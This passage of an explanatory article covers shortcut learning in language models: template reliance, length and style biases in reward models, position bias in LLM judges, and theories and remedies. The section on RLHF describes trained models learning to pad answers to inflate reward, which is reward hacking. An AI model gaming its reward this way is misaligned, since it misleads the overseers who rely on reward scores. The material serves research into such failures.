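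Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had tied each template to a subject area, and that the template can override the meaning, since antonym prompts scored about as high as synonym prompts. But the last two rows don't fit this account well. The 13B model scored 13% when the right template was filled with random words and 84% when a different template kept the same meaning, so it seems to have relied much more on the words than on the sequence of parts of speech. The smallest model, however, lost 40 points on paraphrases, so it may have relied more on the form of the sentence.

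In the controlled experiment, the models got more than 70% of the disfluent (nonsense) prompts wrong. This also contradicts a common description of the study, found in Zewe's article for MIT News, that the models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense.

The antonym result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the prompts don't reverse the meaning. For example, to "lack a detachment" is to be connected. Another of the paper's examples, "Common ignorance suggests that" one thing "rarely connects to" another, implies that people who know better would see a connection.

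The vague wording also makes it unclear whether some of the "wrong" answers were mistakes. One prompt was "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The expected answer was "London", because the pair came from the facts about capitals, but the model answered "England". The prompt doesn't mention capitals, and in training this wording had always been followed by the name of a country. Someone who had learned English only from these sentences might well give the same answer.

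In this experiment, the phrasing was almost the only sign of which fact the researchers wanted. The fall from 94% to 40% shows that the model had learned to link a phrasing with a kind of answer, but not that it would ignore a better cue, because it had none. A stronger test would name the fact, for instance with the words "the capital of", in a sentence pattern from another subject area.

### Did the models simply remember the pairs?

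A model that has memorised "Paris" and "France" as a pair might answer "France" to any prompt that mentions Paris. Shaib and colleagues argue that such a model would score high on every type of prompt, whichever subject area's template was used. The fine-tuned models did not, so memorised pairs can't explain the whole result.

The name could still account for many of the right answers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some of a transformer's attention heads retrieve the same facts about a person whatever the question is. These heads retrieve "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes factual recall as the sum of several such mechanisms. If so, a name can push a model towards the person's best-known associations even when the rest of the sentence makes no sense.

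This is a problem for the Paris example because most people would connect Paris with France anyway. The example needs a control in which the nonsense follows a different template. The fine-tuning experiment included such a control, and with random words, all three models did slightly better with another area's template than with the right one. The match between template and area therefore doesn't explain their right answers on these prompts.

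*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) uses a related control, which checks that a model does not produce a fact when prompted about a different relation. Without such a check, a model could get the right answer from the name alone.

### Testing models that are already trained

Researchers usually can't control which templates a model meets in training, so Shaib and colleagues also devised a procedure for finished models. They applied it to FlanV2, a collection of training data that inserts items from existing datasets into fixed prompt wordings. The procedure has three steps:

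1. Collect the prompt wordings from the training data.
2. Combine every item with every wording, and write synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions of each wording.
3. Run the exact prompts. For each item, the wordings that lead to a right answer count as "in-domain" and the others as "cross-domain". Then compare scores on the other four versions between the two groups, leaving out items that the model gets right with every wording.

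The table shows the results for two of the datasets. The task in Sentiment140 is to classify a tweet as positive, negative or neutral, and e-SNLI is a version of the entailment dataset SNLI. Each cell gives the in-domain score followed by the cross-domain score.

| Model and dataset | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Sentiment140 | 85% → 48% | 46% → 33% | 15% → 14% | 59% → 24% |
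| OLMo-2-7B, e-SNLI | 61% → 46% | 35% → 29% | 33% → 31% | 48% → 43% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Sentiment140 | 33% → 33% | 67% → 22% | 83% → 56% | 50% → 67% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, e-SNLI | 84% → 81% | 53% → 53% | 60% → 56% | 72% → 73% |
| GPT-4o, Sentiment140 | 69% → 36% | 50% → 14% | 50% → 50% | 75% → 57% |
| GPT-4o, e-SNLI | 44% → 21% | 89% → 72% | 89% → 74% | 33% → 21% |

According to the paper, a model that relies on templates should score high on all the in-domain prompts, including the antonym and disfluent ones, and much lower on the cross-domain ones. OLMo-2-7B doesn't fit this description on Sentiment140, where it scored only 15% on in-domain disfluent prompts. Its scores are closer to another pattern in the paper, in which a model links particular words with a task.

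Llama-4-Maverick's scores on e-SNLI barely changed when the instructions were altered. The researchers suggest that it had memorised the items, but a model that can do the task should also score steadily with synonyms and paraphrases. GPT-4o's scores dropped more, but on e-SNLI it scored twice as high with nonsense instructions as with synonyms, which would be odd for a model that had learned to depend on familiar instructions. A capable model can sometimes guess the task from the rest of the prompt, and the prompts in the published sentiment examples still listed the three possible labels.

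The tests also seem to have been very small. Llama-4-Maverick's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth, which suggests only six and nine prompts. GPT-4o's scores on the same dataset are consistent with 16 and 14 prompts. If those numbers are right, GPT-4o's 33-point drop for synonyms has a margin of error of about plus or minus 34 points.

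A more basic problem is that the procedure sorts prompts by whether the model answered them correctly, then tests the model on close variants of the same prompts. This can produce a gap without any link between templates and subject areas. Suppose a model answers 80% of close variants correctly for half of the combinations of item and wording, and 20% for the other half. If we sort the combinations by the result on one variant, the model will get another variant right 68% of the time in the successful group (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 32% in the other (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). This 36-point gap is about as large as the drops for OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o on Sentiment140 synonyms.

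Differences of this kind are common. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and found that one wording was rarely the best or worst for every item. The interaction between wording and item accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. Sorting the prompts by wordings known to come from each dataset's training examples, instead of by the model's success, would avoid the problem.

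Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative, because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. They also report that links between templates and subject areas can weaken the effect of safety training.

### Related findings from 2026

Two studies from 2026 found related effects, although neither repeated the experiment. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearer case. It examines Tülu 3, an open model whose public training data include about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that correct the false assumption. Tülu 3 learned to make the same kind of correction even when the assumption was true. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

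This question has a clear right answer, unlike the vague sentences about Paris, but its wording leads the model away from that answer. The researchers also tested the cause by training models on different amounts of this data. Models wrongly rejected true statements less often when the training data had fewer false questions or more true ones with proper answers.

In another test, Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The accuracy of Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed, so the new style had not simply made the questions harder.

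The cue can also be a single word. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and the model sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with computer code. Newer models make similar mistakes, but their training data are private, so the cause is harder to establish. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer.

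The other study concerns unlearning, or training a model to stop producing certain information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of ten invented authors, then trained it on harmless questions to see whether the names came back. Questions about the same authors' birthplaces or occupations restored few or none of the names. Questions that asked for the full names of other authors restored many more, even though they never mentioned the original ten.

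Yoon and colleagues attribute the recovery to similar sentence structure. But the form of the sentence and the kind of answer changed together, as in the experiment with OLMo-2. The questions that restored the names also asked for full names, so the recovery could come from practice at giving names. Their measure of similarity also mixes shared words with shared grammar, because it counts the character changes needed to turn one sentence into another.

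## Reward models that score length and style

A reward model scores other models' answers, whereas the models in the earlier cases answered questions themselves. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for answers people prefer. Developers use it to pick the best of several answers or to train another model to write answers with high rewards.

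Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. The usual method converts the difference between the two rewards, r, into a probability with the logistic function:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model gives an answer a 50% probability of being preferred when both answers get equal rewards, and 73% when its reward is one point higher. Training adjusts the model so that it gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Its accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward, so random guessing gives 50%.

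### Length in the preference data

If people choose the longer answer more often than not, a reward model can fit their choices better by rewarding length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this on three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, and Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one written under instructions to be unhelpful is automatically labeled as worse. The last column gives the average correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

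| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would score less than six points below the trained model. Choosing by length often conflicts with the label in all three datasets, because the shorter answer is preferred in roughly 37–44% of pairs. But nobody expects a reward model to match every label, so its errors on these pairs can be mistaken for ordinary disagreement.

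The rewards seem to depend on length far more than the preference labels do. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' predictions stayed uncertain for most training pairs. Where the predictions were confident, the preferred answer was usually the longer one, and most of the confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

Formatting can also become a shortcut, because the strongest chat models tend to write long answers with headings and bold type. *UNMASK*, the automated search for shortcuts, found surface patterns in preference data too.

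### Right and wrong answers in three styles

RewardBench, long the standard test of reward models, typically pairs a good answer from a strong model with a bad one from a weak model. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from correctness, using about 1,300 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the right and wrong answers, and the researchers checked them with human reviewers, known solutions or code tests.

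Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Every right answer meets every wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

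If a reward model favours long, formatted answers, that preference agrees with the correct choice in the easy comparisons and conflicts with it in the hard ones. In the normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer, with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, got 4.66. By the formula above, the model gave the longer wrong answer a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

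These are some of the 2024 results:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | 63.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested, but it scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is below chance. It scored only 28.4% on hard maths and 30.7% on hard code, so in these areas style was leading it to choose the wrong answer. Safety raised the hard average, since the model's overall safety score of 95.7% is possible only if it got at least 87% of the hard safety comparisons right. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern and seems to prefer plainer answers.

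The normal comparisons serve as a control because they show how often a model misses the error when style doesn't help. But style isn't perfectly separate from content. GPT-4o made the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, so a concise solution may leave out steps that would help a reward model check it.

### Newer reward models

These scores are now out of date. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight new reward models, seven of them on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had filtered. The eighth also used rejected pairs with their labels reversed. The last row of the table comes from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) and describes a model that reasons before it scores.

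| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% |

The best model scored only four points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues credit the filtering of the training pairs, and in an earlier trial, 12 million unfiltered pairs had brought no improvement. The data can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models were trained on the same pairs and scored 16 points apart on the hard comparisons.

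RewardBench, the older standard test, would have shown little of this progress. Skywork's previous 27-billion-parameter model had already scored 94.3% on it while getting only 42.1% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons right.

A high hard score doesn't rule out a bias against length, because that bias would help on the hard comparisons. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for this with school maths problems. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a right answer in two versions, of about 171 and 477 words. All five reward models they tested, including three from the Skywork-V2 series, chose the right answer at significantly different rates depending on its length. The oldest model favoured the long version, but several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to prefer the wrong answer. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the old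 bias overcorrected.

Real human choices give a less clear test. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of answers in which a person had rejected the one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. On average, five reward models scored the person's choice higher in 32.8% of pairs. That is well below chance, but selecting only these pairs could produce such a score. If 70% of people would prefer the longer answer in some pair, a reward model that correctly predicts the majority will still be marked wrong whenever the test uses a choice made by someone in the other 30%. RM-Bench avoids this problem because its wrong answers contain errors.

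### Language models as judges

Developers also ask ordinary language models which of two answers is better. The order of the answers shouldn't matter, so researchers can check for a position shortcut by presenting each pair in both orders.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges in March and April 2026. They measured how often each judge chose the answer in one position and how far that share was from 50%. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers, the difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time.

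That measure can miss changes that cancel out, so the researchers also counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. The median judge changed its verdict 9% of the time on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. Repeating the test in the same order would not have revealed the problem, because a judge that always favours the same position gives consistent verdicts. Qwen's verdicts, for example, were almost perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have affected the results.

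Position bias also depends on the material being judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of 4.1 points in one study, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first once. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was swapped, while *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts.

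Judges can also favour longer answers, much as some models favoured longer options in multiple-choice tests. AlpacaEval has a language model compare a system's answers with those of a baseline, and reports how often the system wins. Developers could raise this win rate by making answers longer, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) added a correction. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the correction uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the system and the difference in length. It then estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

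Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, at most about 0.01 for any judge. They warn that this holds only for their instructions and their measure. The result is puzzling because if people prefer longer answers, a judge that agrees with them should show some correlation.

### Are longer answers simply better?

People may have good reason to prefer longer answers, since they can contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), GPT-4 answered AlpacaEval's questions either concisely or in detail. The table shows how often its answers beat the baseline according to people, the judge, and the judge with the length correction.

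| GPT-4's answers | People | Judge | Judge, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

Asking for detail raised the win rate by about 50 points, whether people or the uncorrected judge picked the winner. The correction cut the judge's gain to 19 points, much further from the human result. A correction that improves the ranking of many systems can therefore still undervalue answers that are longer because they say more.

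Removing the effect of length from a reward model's scores has a similar drawback. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of doing this lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate signal, but their results suggest that reward models relied on it too much. They removed pairs from the training data until longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the reward model seems to have learned little besides length, although it also had fewer examples to learn from. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, which is still well above chance. Where correctness matters, as in RM-Bench, a reward model should score a correct answer above a wrong one, however detailed the wrong one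 is.

### Training a model to maximise the score

In the other cases, the test items stay the same whatever the model does, but a reward model often scores answers from a language model that is being trained to get high rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If padding earns a higher reward, the language model will learn to pad, and answers on which the shortcut fails will become more common.

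Merely choosing the answer with the highest reward can have the same effect. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong but padded enough to outscore the other 95%. The best-scoring of 16 answers will be one of these 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and the best-scoring of 64 will be one 96% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models against their three reward models and grouped the answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens. They then compared rewards within each group to measure how much the answers had improved apart from getting longer.

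| Dataset | Average length, in tokens | Total gain in reward | Gain at the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 (2%) |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 (53%) |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 (27%) |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, but most of the gain still came from length.

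Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A simulated panel of language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges' preference for longer answers can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were longer still. The researchers suspect that the penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description.

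*BiasReducer* reports a more recent experiment with RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that got 34.9% of the hard comparisons right. Training Qwen3-4B against it lengthened the average answer from 274 to 331 words. In ratings by Claude Sonnet 5, unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while quality barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

Liu, Miao and colleagues then edited the reward model, which computes its reward as a weighted sum of internal features. They reduced the weights along directions that vary with attributes such as length and confidence. Training against the edited version gave answers of 285 words, with a verbosity of 0.58 and a quality of 4.53. With a small Llama model, the edit also shortened the answers, but quality stayed the same as with the unedited reward.

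*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one pattern may just lead training to exploit another. In these two runs, the judge's rating for flattery and undue agreement with the user fell, from 0.08 to 0.04 for Qwen and from 0.11 to 0.03 for Llama. However, the method was also designed to correct for that pattern.

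## Why training settles on surface patterns

Training reduces a loss that depends only on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. The same probability produces the same loss whether the model used the sentence's grammar or just matched the verb to the nearest noun. Reward models learned to favour length, and BERT learned to favour word overlap, from this kind of signal.

### What the loss rewards

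Take a task with two possible answers and a shortcut that gives the right one on 95% of the training items. The model gives each item a score, and the margin m is that score with a plus sign if it favours the right answer and a minus sign if it favours the wrong one. The logistic loss for one item is:

loss = ln(1 + e^−m)

Training changes the model's weights in proportion to the slope of this curve, so each item pulls on them with a strength of:

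gradient weight = 1 / (1 + e^m)

An item's gradient weight equals the probability the model gives to the wrong answer, so items the model already gets right with confidence have little influence on further training. At the start, every margin is about zero and every gradient weight is about 0.5. Suppose the model then learns only the shortcut, until its margin is +3 on agreeing items and −3 on conflicting ones.

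| | Agreeing items (95%) | Conflicting items (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient weight of each item | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| Pull of the whole group at the start | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Pull of the whole group now | 0.045 | 0.048 |

The agreeing items pull the model towards relying on the shortcut more, while the conflicting items pull it towards relying on the shortcut less. In a model that uses only the shortcut, these effects cancel at a margin of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, so the model will stop near that margin.

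The intended rule is right on every item, so both groups still pull the model towards it. But the pull from the agreeing items has fallen by about 90%, and the total pull has fallen from 0.5 to 0.093. The model now learns the intended rule at less than a fifth of the original speed. Over half of the remaining pull comes from the conflicting items, although they make up only 5% of the data. Without them, the margin would keep growing. At a margin of 6, the gradient weight is 0.0025, and the model almost stops learning the intended rule. The networks in the question-formation experiments were in this position because their training questions included no conflicting items.

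Errors on the conflicting items raise the model's loss but don't identify the right rule. A large model can reduce this loss by memorising each conflicting item, which means 50 exceptions in a training set of 1,000. The model then gets every training item right, its margins can keep growing, and the training signal favouring the intended rule weakens. The memorised exceptions don't help it with new conflicting items.

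Bihani and Rayz cite evidence that language models pick up shortcuts mainly early in training, because learning the most frequent patterns reduces the average loss fastest.

### Simplicity bias

The arithmetic above assumes that the model learns the shortcut first. One explanation for why it would is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this on artificial data in which they could measure simplicity. Each item had 50 numerical features. A single cut-off at zero on the first feature gave the right answer for 95% of items. Each of the other 49 features gave the right answer for every item, but its range was split into seven bands that alternated between the two possible answers, so a network had to find six boundaries to use it.

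The researchers trained six networks of different sizes. All scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new items, about the highest score possible from the first feature alone. When the researchers shuffled that feature between items so that it no longer predicted the answer, accuracy fell to about 50%, even though any one of the other 49 features was enough for a perfect score. Networks trained without the first feature scored 100%, which shows that the networks could learn the complex features but didn't when a simpler, less accurate one was available.

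The networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training items, more than the first feature can explain. They had probably memorised most of the items on which that feature failed, as in the logistic example.

Shah and colleagues also trained GRUs, one of the sequence models used in the question-formation experiments, on data in which every feature was fully predictive, and these too relied only on the simplest feature. Networks trained on real text and photographs are usually less extreme, and most of those in the earlier cases got at least some conflicting items right. It is also unclear how to count the boundaries in a feature such as word overlap. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations had been limited to partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply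 a definition and a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias leads a network to learn simple features first, and gradient starvation explains why it doesn't then learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the idea into a general theory, based on the mechanism in the logistic example. Once one feature is enough to get an item right, the item's gradient shrinks, which leaves less gradient for learning every other feature.

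The paper illustrates this with two crescent-shaped groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

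The main theorem concerns two features that occur together in the training items. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then:

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the first feature makes the network use the second one less, even though the second has not changed. The proof covers very wide networks, which are easier to analyse, and tasks with two possible answers.

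The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the square of the network's output scores. In the logistic example, this would discourage large margins, so the agreeing items would keep more of their influence on training. But starvation can be useful when the dominant feature works equally well on new data, because ignoring the weaker features may stop the network from fitting noise.

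Starvation is a better explanation when the shortcut has no exceptions. When there are exceptions, the items that conflict with the shortcut still strongly influence training, as the table shows. The networks of Shah and colleagues were trained on data that included such items and still did not learn the better features, so memorisation probably also played a part.

### Ease of use against accuracy

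A third account uses two measurements to predict which feature a model will rely on. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call the first extractability, which is how easily a small separate classifier can detect the feature from a pretrained model's internal activity. The second is the evidence for the feature, which is how consistently it occurs with the answer in the data used for further training. They found that models needed less evidence to rely on a feature when it was more extractable.

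This may explain why BERT could identify the subject of a verb but did not use it on HANS. Word overlap may have been easier to extract than who did what to whom, and MultiNLI contained only 128 clear items showing that overlap was not enough. The account is testable because the researchers measure extractability before the further training begins. If they instead called a feature "easy" because the network later learned it, the explanation would be circular.

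*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) makes a similar distinction between a feature's predictivity and its availability, and varies the two separately. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines predictivity as the share of items on which the feature alone gives the right answer. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. Researchers measure it in different ways, such as how few parameters a model needs to learn the feature or how well the feature can be read from an untrained network.

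The 2023 paper found that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. It also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, is bound to have this bias, whereas a purely linear model is not. The bias therefore comes partly from the network, and cleaner statistics in the data would not remove it entirely.

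*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias in models that learn from rewards rather than labelled examples. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that training suppresses features a network doesn't use, even some that predict the answer perfectly, but that one can often still partly read them from the network's internal activity. These features may therefore remain available for later use.

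### Is every single-word cue spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, focus on flaws in the data instead. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the answer, because the context can always reverse its effect. In symbols, P(answer | word) should equal P(answer) for every word. By this standard, the links between "not" and contradiction and between "amazing" and a positive review are both spurious.

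Almost any large dataset fails this standard. Suppose two answers are equally common and a word appears with one of them 55% of the time. Over 100 occurrences, 55% is one standard error from 50% and could easily be chance, but over 10,000 occurrences it is ten standard errors away. As a dataset grows, smaller habits of its writers become detectable as artefacts.

Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a word's correlation with the answer does not show whether the word affects it. He used a small artificial grammar, but film reviews can illustrate the point. A director's name may appear more often in positive reviews, although swapping it for another name would not change the reviewer's opinion. Conversely, if "not good" and "not bad" are equally common, "not" predicts nothing by itself, but deleting it reverses the meaning. Since nearly every word correlates with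 the answer to some extent, Eisenstein concludes that researchers must understand the task to decide which correlations are a problem.

Eisenstein's position is more useful in practice. The standard set by Gardner and colleagues describes an ideal dataset, but so many words count as artefacts under it that we can't use it to identify the few a model will misuse. To find those, we also need to know how easily the model can use each pattern.

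### Shortcuts as shorter computations

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses "shortcut" in another sense, for a way to get the result of a long process in fewer steps. Suppose a list of 100 instructions, each "press" or "leave", controls a light switch, and we want to know whether the light ends up on. We could follow the instructions one at a time, but a transformer with only a few layers cannot take 100 steps in a row. It could instead combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for all 100 instructions, because 2⁷ is 128. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can handle any process with a fixed number of states in this way, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

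Such a shortcut is an exact method, unlike a cue that only usually works. But the versions transformers learned in training were less reliable. They did well on sequences like those in the training data, but failed on longer sequences and on those with an unusual proportion of "press" instructions. An in-distribution test set would miss this fault too, even though it involves no surface pattern.

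### Reweighting, variety and scale

When conflicting items have little effect on the loss because they are rare, one remedy is to weight them more heavily. In the logistic example, giving each conflicting item 19 times the weight makes the two groups' total weights equal. At margins of +3 and −3, the agreeing items then pull the model towards the shortcut with a strength of 0.024, and the conflicting items pull it away with a strength of 0.476, so the net effect is away from the shortcut. This works only while the model still gets the conflicting items wrong. If it has memorised them, their gradient weights are close to zero, and multiplying by 19 makes little difference.

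Sagawa and colleagues, who measured the accuracy gaps on birds, hair colour and MultiNLI, ran into this problem with a related method called group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. Large networks could fit every group in the training data almost perfectly, so the method often helped little by itself. When the researchers also limited the size of the weights more strictly or stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 points.

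In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) then found that enlarging a network could improve its average accuracy while making it less accurate on the smallest groups, even with reweighting. Discarding items on which the shortcut gives the right answer, until the groups were equal in size, worked better. The shortcut then fails on half of the remaining items instead of, say, 5%, so a network that relies on it has many more exceptions to memorise. However, this discards most of the data. All of these methods also require someone to identify the shortcut and sort the training items by it.

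More varied data can help without such sorting, but the result depends on the kind of variety. Training on examples like those in HANS taught BERT not to rely on overlap but also gave it new shortcuts. More varied statements made question-forming networks more likely to learn a general rule, though not always the right one.

The evidence that more pretraining reduces reliance on surface patterns is mixed. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa could learn to prefer grammatical rules over surface ones, but only after pretraining on a very large amount of text. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) conclude that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps when a model fails on new data because it extrapolates poorly to unfamiliar material, but not when it fails because it learned a bias in its training data.

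That fits the question-formation experiments, where the pretrained models' task data were ambiguous but did not favour the positional rule. It fits the HANS results less well. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, scored about 22 points higher on HANS after both were trained on the same biased MultiNLI data. The two models differ in other ways, but pretraining may sometimes help with biased data too, perhaps by making the intended rule easier to extract.

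### Averaging over edited inputs

One can also leave the trained model unchanged and adjust how it is used. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) create a version of each input for every possible value of the shortcut, then average the model's predictions over these versions. In one of their tasks, a model decides from a short biography whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is gender.

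Suppose that 95% of the attorneys in the training data were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. A model that learned these proportions exactly would add ln 19, or 2.94, to the log-odds of "attorney" for a man and subtract it for a woman. The margin in the logistic example is also 2.94. If the job details alone make "attorney" 70% likely, the model gives "attorney" a probability of 98% for the male version of the biography and 11% for the female version.

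The simple average is 54% whichever version the model received, which favours the right answer but with too little confidence. Matton and colleagues prove that equal weights rank the inputs correctly, and that a different set of weights also gives the right probabilities. Weights in this second set are the chances of finding each gender with those job details in the training data, here 68% and 32%, and they bring the average back to 70%. The researchers estimate them from the probability the model gives each edited text, and use equal weights when checks suggest the estimates are unreliable.

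The researchers tested six open models with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. In a second task, the models judged whether a maths solution was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. They fine-tuned the models on data where the shortcut was 95% reliable, then reversed the association for the test. The scores below are averages of AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

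| Task | Ordinary prediction | Averaged over edits | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fine-tuned | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
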